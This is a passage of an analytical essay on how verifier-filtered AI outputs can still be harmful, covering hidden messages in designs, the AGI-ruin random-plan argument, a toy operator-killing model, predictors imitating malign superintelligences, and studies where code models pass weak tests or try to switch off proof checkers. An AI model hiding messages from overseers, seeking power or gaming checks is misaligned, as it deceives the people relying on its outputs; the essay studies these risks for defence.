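Dalrymple (davidad) hoped that the right training objective would protect against unlisted harms. He defended this view against a critic, Joe Collman, in the comments on the post announcing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Collman wrote that he had seen no plausible case for a specification that was both achievable and sufficient (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He feared that a system acting cautiously under many candidate specifications would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path looked least harmful.

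Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely failure, but he thought some valuable tasks could avoid it. His example was a robot that installs solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talks to people only through a highly structured script.

To guard against lock-in, he proposed taking the outcomes that the world model predicts, keeping only those in which the goal comes about, and choosing the actions whose outcomes diverge least from those. This objective penalizes a plan for enforcing facts that the goal doesn't require. If overwork occurs in 0.2% of the weeks in which every hospital stays stocked, a schedule that guarantees overwork has a KL divergence of at least log 500, or about 6.2 nats, from those weeks.

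Collman called the penalty "a two-edged sword". People want many additional facts to be highly likely because the specification doesn't capture everything they care about. If drivers get proper rest in only half of the weeks that go well for the hospitals, the objective penalizes a schedule that guarantees rest, though less than it penalizes one that guarantees overwork. Collman also questioned the starting point, since most ways of avoiding a catastrophe, as the specification defines one, might be highly undesirable. Dalrymple's fail-safe was to give the system goals that count only outcomes up to a fixed date, and Collman asked whether the guarantee would also lapse on that date.

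A more serious weakness for the firm is that the penalty covers only facts that the world model represents. The firm's model leaves out working hours, so it can predict identical outcomes for a schedule that wears out the drivers and one that doesn't. Human demonstrations do better here, because a dispatcher's habits shape the schedule whether or not anyone has modelled the reasons for them.

Dalrymple and Collman also disagreed about hidden messages. Dalrymple raised the possibility that a malicious system could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, then prove that the design meets its specification. The system would be aiming for this narrow loophole, so the protection of 2⁻ᵏ doesn't apply. He expected to reduce the risk by training with GFlowNets, a method that teaches a network to sample outputs in proportion to a score instead of searching for the highest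 one. He thought enough of this training would penalize complicated designs and any heavy bias in the choice among equally complicated ones.

Collman was not persuaded, because a system can manipulate people by leaving information out, which need not make its output more complex. He supposed that indirect manipulation with little added complexity would be very hard, but that very advanced systems could do many very hard things. Dalrymple wanted to fund an experiment on the question by the end of 2025, in the style of the "sleeper agents" work, in which researchers deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model and then try to remove it. ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of his programme in November 2025.

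In a separate discussion, about placing provable code between an AI system and the world, Dalrymple explained how he would limit the information a system can hide in its choice among correct outputs. If the specification has exactly one solution, the system can hide nothing this way. If solutions differ only in an irrelevant respect, such as the order of a list, the designers can convert them all to the same form, in this case by sorting the list. Where that is hard, they can keep the solution inside the box and let users only query it, for example about what to do next, with a proof that equivalent solutions give the same answer.

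Most real problems have many solutions that behave differently. For these, Dalrymple would try to prove an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of solutions, which limits how much information a choice among them can carry. He suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable. If the firm's 20,000 accepted schedules were the only ones possible, each week's choice could carry log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits, or about 2 bits a day.

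When there are too many solutions even for that, he hoped to bound the KL divergence between the system's behaviour and a kind of average over all correct behaviours, with the random choices drawn from a certified source. The bound would limit how much the system can communicate by favouring some solutions over others. He had not worked out the details. One respondent predicted that the computation required would increase as the permitted leak approached zero, but thought a leak of about one bit per sentence might be feasible. That would stop a system from smuggling out a gigabyte but would still let it send a short message.

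None of these limits touches a broad loophole. A random draw can land on a sixteen-hour shift without anybody having sent a message.

### Random plans for ambitious goals

Rob Bensinger makes a strong claim similar to Collman's doubt. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines drawing a random plan from all possible plans in a formal language, weighted by length. Beyond that, we know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed). He argues that carrying out the plan would kill all humans with very high probability.

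Bensinger argues that achieving such a hard goal usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. He also argues that a plan is more likely to succeed, almost whatever its goal, if it gathers resources and removes threats, and that people are both. They are made of useful matter, they depend on food, water and air that the plan could use for something else, and they might build a rival AI. Bensinger locates the danger in the plans themselves, so his argument doesn't depend on an AI system having a will of its own. In the notation used here, P is a simplicity-weighted distribution over all plans, S is the set of plans that achieve the goal, and he expects λ to be close to 1.

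Gathering resources is a very broad loophole because it helps with nearly every difficult goal and can take thousands of forms. It could therefore appear in most successful plans, even if no single route to disaster does. This answers the objection that a random choice among successful plans ought to be fairly safe as long as some of them are harmless.

Nobody has counted the plans, so the claim of "very high probability" rests entirely on reasoning about what a plan needs to succeed. That reasoning is fairly convincing for the distribution that Bensinger describes, and weighting by length probably strengthens it. A plan that lists every step towards emulating a brain would be enormous, while a plan that builds a powerful search process to find the steps could be short. A short plan is unlikely to include anything that would keep that process from harming people.

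However, the argument applies only to goals beyond anything humans have achieved, and keeping hospitals stocked isn't one. It also assumes a filter that checks only whether a plan succeeds, whereas a verifier would reject plans whose predicted effects include deaths. The argument therefore carries over only to harm the verifier doesn't model. There may still be a great deal of such harm, since a plan that acquires enough power to emulate a brain can do damage in many ways that nobody listed.

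The most important reply is that nobody has to sample from all the plans that could be written down. People with ambitious goals rarely begin by wiping out their potential competitors, so a base distribution that imitates people gives such plans little weight. Bensinger accepts that human plans are different, because humans have largely overlapping values and ways of thinking. He denies that training on human data is enough to reproduce this overlap in a system that can build a brain emulation. In the words of MIRI's essay, "You don't need to be a human in order to model humans", just as a weather model doesn't need to be a cloud. He expects most systems that imitate people successfully to be complex, alien optimization processes that happen to be good at imitation.

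This claim is about the model's internal process, but the loophole share depends only on its outputs. An alien process has the same P(L) as human dispatchers if the schedules it drafts have the same distribution as theirs. The internal process matters when a task is unlike anything in the training data, because two processes that agree on every familiar task can disagree on an unfamiliar one. Bensinger thinks novel science consists almost entirely of such tasks.

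A comment under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects to picturing training as a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. Training favours simple networks, so it should be pictured as a random draw from the simple ones that fit. The commenter wasn't sure how much this matters for the argument. This preference for simplicity gives some reason to hope that a model will extend human behaviour to new tasks in a regular way, but it doesn't show that the simplest extension of what people do is the one they would choose.

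### The murderous shortcut

The murderous shortcut game is a toy model that quantifies the random-plan argument. An AI agent has to build a Lego tower of N bricks in N steps while a human operator stands by. At each step it places a normal brick, places a wobbly brick, does nothing, or presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. It chooses at random, independently at each step. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button, δ, to 10⁻²⁰ per step. Placing a normal brick and placing a wobbly brick each have probability 1/4, and doing nothing has probability 1/2 − δ.

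Capability training then ensures that the agent always finishes the tower. The model represents this by conditioning on success, as a filter does. How likely is the agent to have killed the operator?

In the first version of the game, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. A harmless step that adds a brick has probability 1/2, and a murderous one has probability δ, so the operator's chance of surviving, given a finished tower of N bricks, is 1/(1 + 2δ)ᴺ. Murder becomes more likely than survival only when the tower has about 10²⁰ bricks.

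In the second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. The agent can finish harmlessly only by placing a normal brick every time, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks no longer lead to the tower being knocked over, so each remaining step succeeds with probability of about 1/2 instead of 1/4. If we sum over the steps at which the first murder could happen, the odds that a finished tower involved murder are about 4δ × (2ᴺ − 1) to one, and they roughly double with each extra brick.

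| Bricks in the tower | Chance of murder, given a finished tower |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

Before filtering, the probability that the agent kills the operator within 75 steps is below 10⁻¹⁸. The probability of a finished tower of 75 bricks is even lower, near 10⁻⁴², and most of it comes from runs in which the agent killed the operator. Keeping a tower of 1,000 bricks safe would require training to reduce δ to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is infeasible.

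The murder enlarges the set of later actions that lead to success only in the second version, where the advantage compounds with every step. An AI system that copies itself onto a thousand servers would gain a similar advantage for as long as the copies kept running. The advantage still grows exponentially, though more slowly, when the operator is less clumsy. If each wobbly brick has only a 10% chance of making the living operator knock the tower over, then by the same calculation murder becomes more likely than not at about 826 bricks instead of 65.

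Most of the risk in this example comes from assuming that the agent chooses each brick independently. A person who knows that wobbly bricks cause trouble avoids them every time. Suppose that one run in a million from the base distribution imitates a careful builder who uses only normal bricks, while the rest behave as before. The pass rate is then at least one in a million, however tall the tower. For 75 bricks, the chance of murder in a finished tower is at most 75 × 10⁻²⁰ divided by 10⁻⁶, which is less than one in a trillion. For 1,000 bricks, it is at most one in 100 billion.

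Because skill carries over from one step to the next, a human-like base distribution makes honest success far more common, even if it doesn't make murder any rarer. This protection disappears when the task is so hard that no careful builder in the base distribution could finish it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, explicitly assumes the condition in her scheme, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. In this scheme, an AI system learns what a user wants by asking questions in a formal language, each with an explanation in ordinary words. Because a question could itself manipulate the user, the system picks its questions by quantilization. Her key assumption is that producing a useful question takes much less optimization than producing a malicious one.

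If one question in 1,000 is useful and one in a billion is malicious, the system can draw from the top thousandth of its base distribution and pick a malicious question at most once in a million draws. The margin of safety is the gap between the two rarities, about 20 bits. Kosoy's assumption that malicious outputs are much rarer than useful ones is plausible for questions to a user. Bensinger argues, in effect, that the reverse is true for brain emulation, and in the second tower game the gap changes sign between 64 and 65 bricks. The assumption therefore needs checking for each task, and it becomes harder to defend as the task gets longer.

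### Conditioning on a rare success

When no human in the base distribution could do the task, filtering may also change whom the model imitates. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A language model that predicts text must likewise give more probability to AI authors as its users insist on better output, and some of those authors may be malign.

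Hubinger and colleagues count both prompting and fine-tuning as conditioning. A verifier also conditions on success, even if the prompt never mentions it, because discarding the failures leaves only drafts whose imitated authors succeeded. Suppose one draft in a million imitates a powerful AI system that always passes the verifier, and the rest imitate people. If the human imitations pass 2% of the time, the AI imitations make up 0.005% of the accepted drafts. That share rises to half if the human imitations pass once in a million attempts, and to 99.9% if they pass once in a billion.

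A malign author also makes narrow loopholes more likely to be triggered, because it sets the necessary details on purpose instead of by chance. If the imitated AI always exploits the forty-bit fault in the navigation software, the chance that an accepted schedule triggers it is 0.005% at the usual pass rate, about a million times higher than with an indifferent source.

A model can imitate a malign superintelligence even if its training data contain no text by one, as long as it gives some credence to one existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues remark that nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. They also warn against conditioning on observations that are too improbable, because a superintelligence that already existed could fake nearly any evidence.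 If users condition on something the model considers less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, they should expect to get that system's output. This threshold depends on the model's beliefs, which may differ from those of its users.

All this assumes that the model is a predictor, and the paper gives little direct evidence that it is. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's fine-tuning may have inclined the model to describe itself as an AI. The Bayesian part of the argument is more secure because it holds for any mixture of sources with different success rates, whether or not the model represents them as authors.

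Hubinger and colleagues consider making the motives of an output's author irrelevant by accepting only machine-checkable proofs, but they think this is unlikely to work. At the time, people knew how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they wanted from a powerful AI, and any verification mechanism would probably have vulnerabilities, especially if humans ever looked at the outputs. The first objection has lost some force for mathematics and software, where formal proof has become much easier. The second is as strong as before, because a malign author would look for the loopholes that a random source rarely finds.

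Their other suggestions aim to make human success more probable relative to AI success. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, although a superintelligence might still influence what humans write. They could train only on data from before powerful AI systems existed, though this would make the model less capable. Or they could split the task into separate subtasks. With the same one-in-a-million share of AI drafts, ten subtasks that people each pass 1% of the time carry a combined risk of about 0.1%. A single task that required passing all ten at once, which people would do with probability 10⁻²⁰, would almost certainly return an AI's draft. The subtasks have to be separate because feeding one run's output into the next makes the whole history improbable again. Risk also accumulates across runs. If each has an independent risk r of imitating a deceptive system, users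 can expect to encounter one after about 1/r runs.

A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes that developers ask a model only for fairly good research and add the results to its training data, so that the quality of what it produces for that request gradually rises. The post's author thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly but not very comforting, since a continuous path might lead from an average human to a dangerous, misaligned system.

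The most cautious suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues is to treat conditioning as safe only for abilities below human level. Delivery schedules are well within that limit. At a pass rate of 2%, the firm is asking only for schedules that a good dispatcher could write.

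## How often accepted programs turn out to be wrong

The delivery firm could measure its loophole share only by finding harms it had not thought to look for. Researchers can come close to this in software. They generate programs, keep those that pass a check, and judge them by a stricter standard, such as a much larger set of tests or the fix that the program's developers wrote. S is the set of programs that pass the first check, H is the set that fail the stricter standard, and λ is the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

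In most of these studies the first check is a test suite, which is much weaker than a proof. A test suite compares the program's results with known answers only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. The size of λ under testing is therefore a poor guide to its size under proof. The formulas still apply, since they don't depend on why a check misses an error, and a test suite resembles a specification with many gaps. The stricter standards also have gaps, so the figures below probably understate λ more often than they overstate it.

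### Patches that delete the problem

The earliest large measurements come from automated program repair. A repair system starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which the fault makes at least one test fail. It generates small edits, called patches, and accepts any that make the program pass every test. GenProg, a prominent early system, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

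*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not actually pass the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code. For the PHP interpreter, the test script was itself a PHP program that GenProg ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success.

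Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that actually passed. Long and Rinard did the same for two later systems, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). They counted every passing patch that each system found in up to 12 hours of search per bug.

| System | Patches that pass all tests | Correct patches | Loophole share, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
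| GenProg | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| SPR, all programs except PHP | 2,558 | 8 | 99.7% |
| SPR, PHP only | 197 | 15 | 92% |
| Prophet, all programs except PHP | 2,564 | 7 | 99.7% |
| Prophet, PHP only | 285 | 18 | 94% |

Most of the wrong patches in the first three rows amount to deleting a piece of the program or making it return early. Qi and colleagues found that this was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Often only one test exercises the faulty feature and no test checks that the feature works, so a program with the feature removed passes the whole suite. One libtiff bug was in a check against integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. To test how many bugs such changes alone could patch, the researchers built a system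 called Kali that can make no others. It found passing patches for 27 bugs, as many as AE, and correct patches for three.

Deletion is a loophole that a system can easily find by chance, because many different edits achieve it. RSRepair searches at random, so its 91% is close to λ for a random draw from the accepted patches. GenProg favours edits that pass more tests, but most of these bugs start with only one failing test, so the test score gives almost no guidance and the search is nearly random too.

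GenProg produced no correct patches when it was rerun with better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran the system again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. When they added tests for those as well, it produced none. This was progress, since no patch is better than a wrong one.

Long and Rinard could compare weak and strong test suites directly because PHP has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in their study. About one passing patch in 15 was correct with the PHP suite, compared with fewer than one in 300 for the other programs. These shares also measure λ if every passing patch is equally likely to be drawn. The patches were not random samples, because SPR and Prophet construct many of their edits specifically to make the tests pass.

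In normal use, both systems try the most promising patches first and return the first one that passes. SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules, Prophet by a model trained on patches that human developers wrote. SPR's first passing patch was wrong for 10 of the 21 bugs where it found any, and Prophet's was wrong for 7 of 22. These shares are far below those in the table, partly because a few bugs with huge numbers of passing patches dominate the pooled counts. The comparison between SPR and Prophet doesn't have that problem, and it gives some support to the idea that a human-like base distribution lowers λ. However, both figures make the systems look more reliable than they are, because Long and Rinard ran these searches only on the 24 of 69 bugs for which at least one version of the search had a correct patch available.

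A larger set of candidates can make a passing patch less likely to be correct. When SPR used a richer set of conditions in its edits, the number of passing patches outside PHP rose from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct ones fell from 8 to 6. The extra candidates used up search time and were mostly wrong.

### Resampling until the tests pass

The simplest way to combine a language model with a test suite is to keep drawing whole programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often the passing program is wrong in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with each task's original tests as the verifier and the much larger hidden test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the stricter standard. For every model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per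 MBPP task. They drew the programs independently, with no feedback from earlier failures, so the study measures λ for the kind of sampling that the restricted distribution describes.

Across several model families, the loophole share λ rose almost in a straight line as a model's accuracy on a single attempt fell. For some weak models, the programs that passed the tests were wrong more often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, so no amount of resampling could make these models as accurate as a single GPT-4o attempt. A typical wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

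Stroebl and colleagues' values for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, help explain the pattern. They call a task easy if at least half of the model's attempts are correct, and hard otherwise. In their simplified model of HumanEval, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first two rows below show their values, and the rest follows from them.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
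|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs among all drafts, P(H) | 13% | 87% |
| Pass rate among wrong programs, P(S \| H) | 25% | 25% |
| Pass rate among all drafts, p | 90% | 35% |
| Change in frequency, P(S \| H)/p | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Loophole share, λ | 3.6% | 63% |

The tests reduce the share of wrong programs on both kinds of task. But on hard tasks, most accepted programs are still wrong because nearly all the drafts were wrong.

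The same values explain why the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew in the experiments as more attempts were allowed, even though each attempt was independent. More attempts change which tasks produce an accepted program, while the loophole share for each task stays the same. About 58% of the tasks are easy for this model. With one attempt per task, most accepted programs come from these easy tasks, and about 16% of all accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually produces an accepted program too, and that figure rises to about 28%.

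Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop making new attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If it does ten times as much harm, their theoretical analysis suggests that most of the models should not be used at all.

For every model tested, the wrong programs that passed the tests also broke rules about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did. Faults that the tests missed tended to come with faults that a simple style checker could have found. This is the more hopeful of the two patterns described earlier for unmodeled harm.

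### Newer measurements with tests

Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have moved to harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. It accepts a patch that passes the tests in the files the developers changed when they fixed the issue, and it runs no other test files. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on the accepted patches of three AI coding tools, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

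The researchers then had a language model write tests designed to separate each patch from the developers' own fix. In these tests, 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the fix. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that 11.0% of the accepted patches are incorrect. This figure measures λ for single submissions, with at most one patch per tool and issue, so it does not cover tools that resubmit until a patch passes.

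One of their examples resembles those in the 2015 study. The SymPy mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The accepted patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the library then also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates.

Some reported rates are lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a human review of 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix. Four were wrong, which gives a λ of 1.85% for those patches, and less if patches identical to the reference are included. The paper also cites 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, from a sample of 101. The candidates in the debugging study were edits to a nearly correct program, and the paper suggests that this explains the low rate, since such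 edits leave little room for error unless the model rewrites the program. The wrong patches did tend to change more than necessary.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures a different quantity, P(S | H), the pass rate among wrong programs. On a sample of 300 programming problems, an average of 8.27% of the incorrect solutions passed the original tests. After the researchers added generated tests, the average fell to 2.11%. The new tests also lowered the pass rate among correct solutions for 134 of the 257 problems that received them, and the researchers dropped some problems because the new tests were too strict.

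Those rates describe the tests applied to existing solutions, whatever process wrote them, and they don't determine λ without knowing how many drafts are wrong. Suppose that every correct program passes:

| Wrong programs among all drafts | λ with the original tests | λ with the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 89% | 68% |

Even with the improved tests, most programs that pass are wrong if the base distribution rarely produces a correct one. Differences in how often correct programs are produced probably explain much of the drop in the share of accepted patches that are wrong, from about 90% in early program repair to about 11% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks and the standards for judging correctness differ, but current models also write correct patches far more often than a search through random edits does.

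### Where verified systems fail

Proofs remove the most obvious weakness of tests, but errors remain. The best-known study of these errors is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates several servers and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It found 16 bugs, at least one in each system, and they fall under the three routes to unmodeled harm.

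Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, a small amount of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Each came from a mismatch between what the proof assumed about this layer and how it behaved, so they are errors of the world model. Chapar assumed that the network never duplicates messages, so when a message arrived twice, a server applied an old update on top of a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.

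Three bugs were in the verification tools. Two could make the tools report an incorrect program as verified, and the third only prevented verification. The last two bugs were in specifications. To demonstrate one of them, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server would no longer recognise a repeated request. A customer's payment might then go through twice, yet the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this out and did not consider it part of the property they had proved.

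The study gives no value for λ, P(L) or P(S | H)/p. Experts wrote these systems to pass verification, and the three systems were chosen for study, not sampled from a base distribution. The study does show where to look for bugs. The faulty interfaces amounted to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. The proofs had removed the kind of bug they covered. In more than eight months, the researchers found no errors in the protocols themselves, although mature unverified systems have many.

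Fonseca and colleagues did not search the verifiers' core or the operating system for bugs, so their count of tool errors may be low. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes tests of verification tools on large numbers of automatically generated programs. An early effort found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. A more recent one found that major commercial tools, which engineers rely on to approve hardware designs for production, could in some cases wrongly declare two designs equivalent. A compiler can also silently turn verified source code into a program that does something else. These findings don't show how many accepted programs were wrong as a result.

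### Proofs of a specification that is too weak

AI models now write large amounts of verified code, which makes it easier to measure how often a loophole lets a wrong program pass with a proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs with proofs for the 10,868 that passed quality checks. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The researchers inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. Roughly 9% of the inspected specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

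These shares are close to λ but can exceed it, because a program may do the right thing even when its specification doesn't require it to. The sample was also small, at most about 125 programs. The candidates were optimized against the verifier, because a model whose proof failed received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. Some models tried to switch off the proof checker or replace the required result with a condition that is always true, and the researchers' validation checks caught those attempts.

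Weak specifications are probably overrepresented among accepted programs, because they are easier to satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues reported one group of Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of that group and 18% of the other Lean tasks. If weakness accounts for the whole difference, the ratio of weakly specified tasks to others will be about twice as high among the successes as among the attempts. The groups differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough indication that P(S | H)/p is above one.

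The risk is greater when a model also writes the specification. In a task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to sort numbers into pairs with no common divisor other than 1. The model's specification required only that the two numbers were not both even, so it would accept 3 and 6. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case. For a lowercase letter, the specification required only that the result be a capital letter, which a program could satisfy by always returning "A". The verifier accepted this specification and also an empty one. Both papers give examples but no value for λ.

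Most weak specifications are not trivial, which makes them hard to screen out. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning to write Dafny, analysed 115 failures. In 60 of them, the program verified but its specification was weaker than the reference. Only 4 had a trivial specification, and the remaining 51 did not verify. Because the sample included only failures, these counts show which kinds of loopholes occur but not how common they are.

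Ordinary tests can catch some faulty specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several versions of one specification, and the program passed verification against all of them. Test cases showed that some versions permitted wrong results.

A faulty specification can also make the verifier reject good programs. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software projects, reports 38 confirmed defects in the specifications of nine of them. The defective specifications were false for the reference program or impossible for any program to satisfy. Such defects lower p but don't themselves create a loophole.

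*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of λ for AI-written proofs. It first reproduces an existing method for writing Python programs via Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those accepted contained no statement of what the result should be. With a pass rate that high, 1/p is barely above one, so the filter amplifies very little, but it also removes very little, and λ stays close to the share of wrong programs among the drafts. A small amplification factor is therefore reassuring only if the verifier also checks something that matters.

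VCG, a system built by Vempaty and colleagues, requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. It also returns failed proofs to the model for repair, so its programs are optimized to pass the check. Of the Rust programs VCG accepted, 11.48% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. The researchers treat these failures as a sign that the specification missed part of the task, though other causes are possible.

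On the second benchmark, 7.79% of all attempts succeeded from start to finish. If those are the accepted programs that also passed the hidden tests, then p was about 9% and P(L) about 1.4%. The delivery firm's P(L) is 40 in a million, about 340 times smaller. Its loophole share, λ, is 0.2%, which is also well below every value these studies measured, so a real firm would need evidence about its own drafts before assuming a figure that low.

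## How the sampling method can weaken the guarantee

The limits derived so far depend on the system drawing from the restricted distribution. Many systems that return only accepted outputs choose among them using a method that takes less computation, which can make a loophole far more than 1/p times as likely as under the base distribution.

### Drawing until a draft passes

Rejection sampling, in which the firm generates drafts one at a time and runs the first that passes, draws from the restricted distribution exactly.

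An accepted schedule x is the first draft with probability P(x). It is the second draft, after one failure, with probability (1 − p)P(x), and the third, after two failures, with probability (1 − p)²P(x). Adding up all the ways it can come out gives

P(x) × (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = P(x)/p

The drawback is the number of draws, which averages 1/p. The firm needs 50 drafts in an average week, and more than 228 about one week in 100. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the average number of draws grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the restricted and base distributions, since the divergence is log(1/p). Even simple formal requirements can take many draws. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports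 that when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for test files for a database engine, only 2 of 500 attempts followed the required grammar.

The derivation assumes that every draft comes from the same distribution, whatever happened to the earlier ones. A system that uses the verifier's error messages to repair its draft breaks this assumption. So does a firm that verifies many drafts in parallel and runs whichever gets its certificate first, because this favours schedules with short proofs. Long shifts satisfy every clause the firm wrote with room to spare, so the quickest proofs may well belong to schedules that overwork the drivers. The firm can avoid this bias by numbering its drafts and running the lowest-numbered one that passes, even if a later draft gets its certificate sooner.

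### Stopping after R draws

The firm can also set a limit of R draws, after which the system abstains and a human dispatcher takes over. The sum above then stops after R terms, and the probability of returning x is

P(x) × (1 − (1 − p)ᴿ)/p

The fraction is the new amplification factor. It can't exceed R because it is a sum of R terms, each at most 1.

| Limit on draws, R | Amplification factor | Chance of abstaining | Chance of running a schedule that overworks drivers |
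|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 82% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 31.8 | 36% | 0.13% |
| 228 | 49.5 | 1% | 0.2% |
| None | 50 | 0% | 0.2% |

For the firm, the limit reduces risk only because the system acts less often. In weeks when it returns a schedule, the chance of overwork is still 0.2%, and in other weeks the drivers depend on the dispatcher. Restarting the system whenever it abstains removes the reduction, since five runs of ten draws amount to one run of 50.

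The limit is much more useful when the pass rate is tiny or unknown. Among the random timetables described earlier, one in a billion passes, and half of those that pass are loopholes. Without a limit, the system would eventually return a passing timetable, with a 50% chance of overwork. With a limit of ten draws, the chance of overwork is at most 5 in a billion, because the system almost always abstains.

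The factor of R holds even if the verifier is hostile. If the system is limited to ten drafts, the chance that any of them does unmodeled harm is at most ten times P(H), however the verifier picks among them. For the firm's usual drafts, the worst case is 2%, compared with 10% when there is no limit.

### Consensus among several models

Limiting the number of draws still relies on a fairly safe base distribution. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) weaken this assumption by using k models and assuming that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They address harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Their algorithm therefore needs no verifier or definition of harm. It only has to sample from each model and compute how likely each model was to produce a given output.

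In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it. It then looks up the probability of y under every model and accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose the firm has three drafting models and an attacker has tampered with one of them. The tampered model produces a certain harmful schedule half the time, and each of the others produces it once in a million drafts. With s = 2, the two smallest probabilities average one in a million and all three average about one in six, so the algorithm accepts this schedule only about six times in every million that it comes up. It comes up in about one round in six, so a round returns it with probability one in a million, and the attacker gains nothing from the tampering.

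The chance of drawing an output y in a round is the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels the denominator and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. That is at most the average over any s models, including the safest ones. Summing over the harmful outputs and the R rounds gives a risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whichever outputs are harmful.

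A similar argument shows that hidden messages can carry only limited information. The algorithm behaves as if it drew R outputs from the safe models and let the unsafe models influence only which of these it returns, or whether it abstains. These R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, the limit is 2 bits per output, which is the amount Dalrymple suggested might be acceptable per day, but the leaks add up over repeated use.

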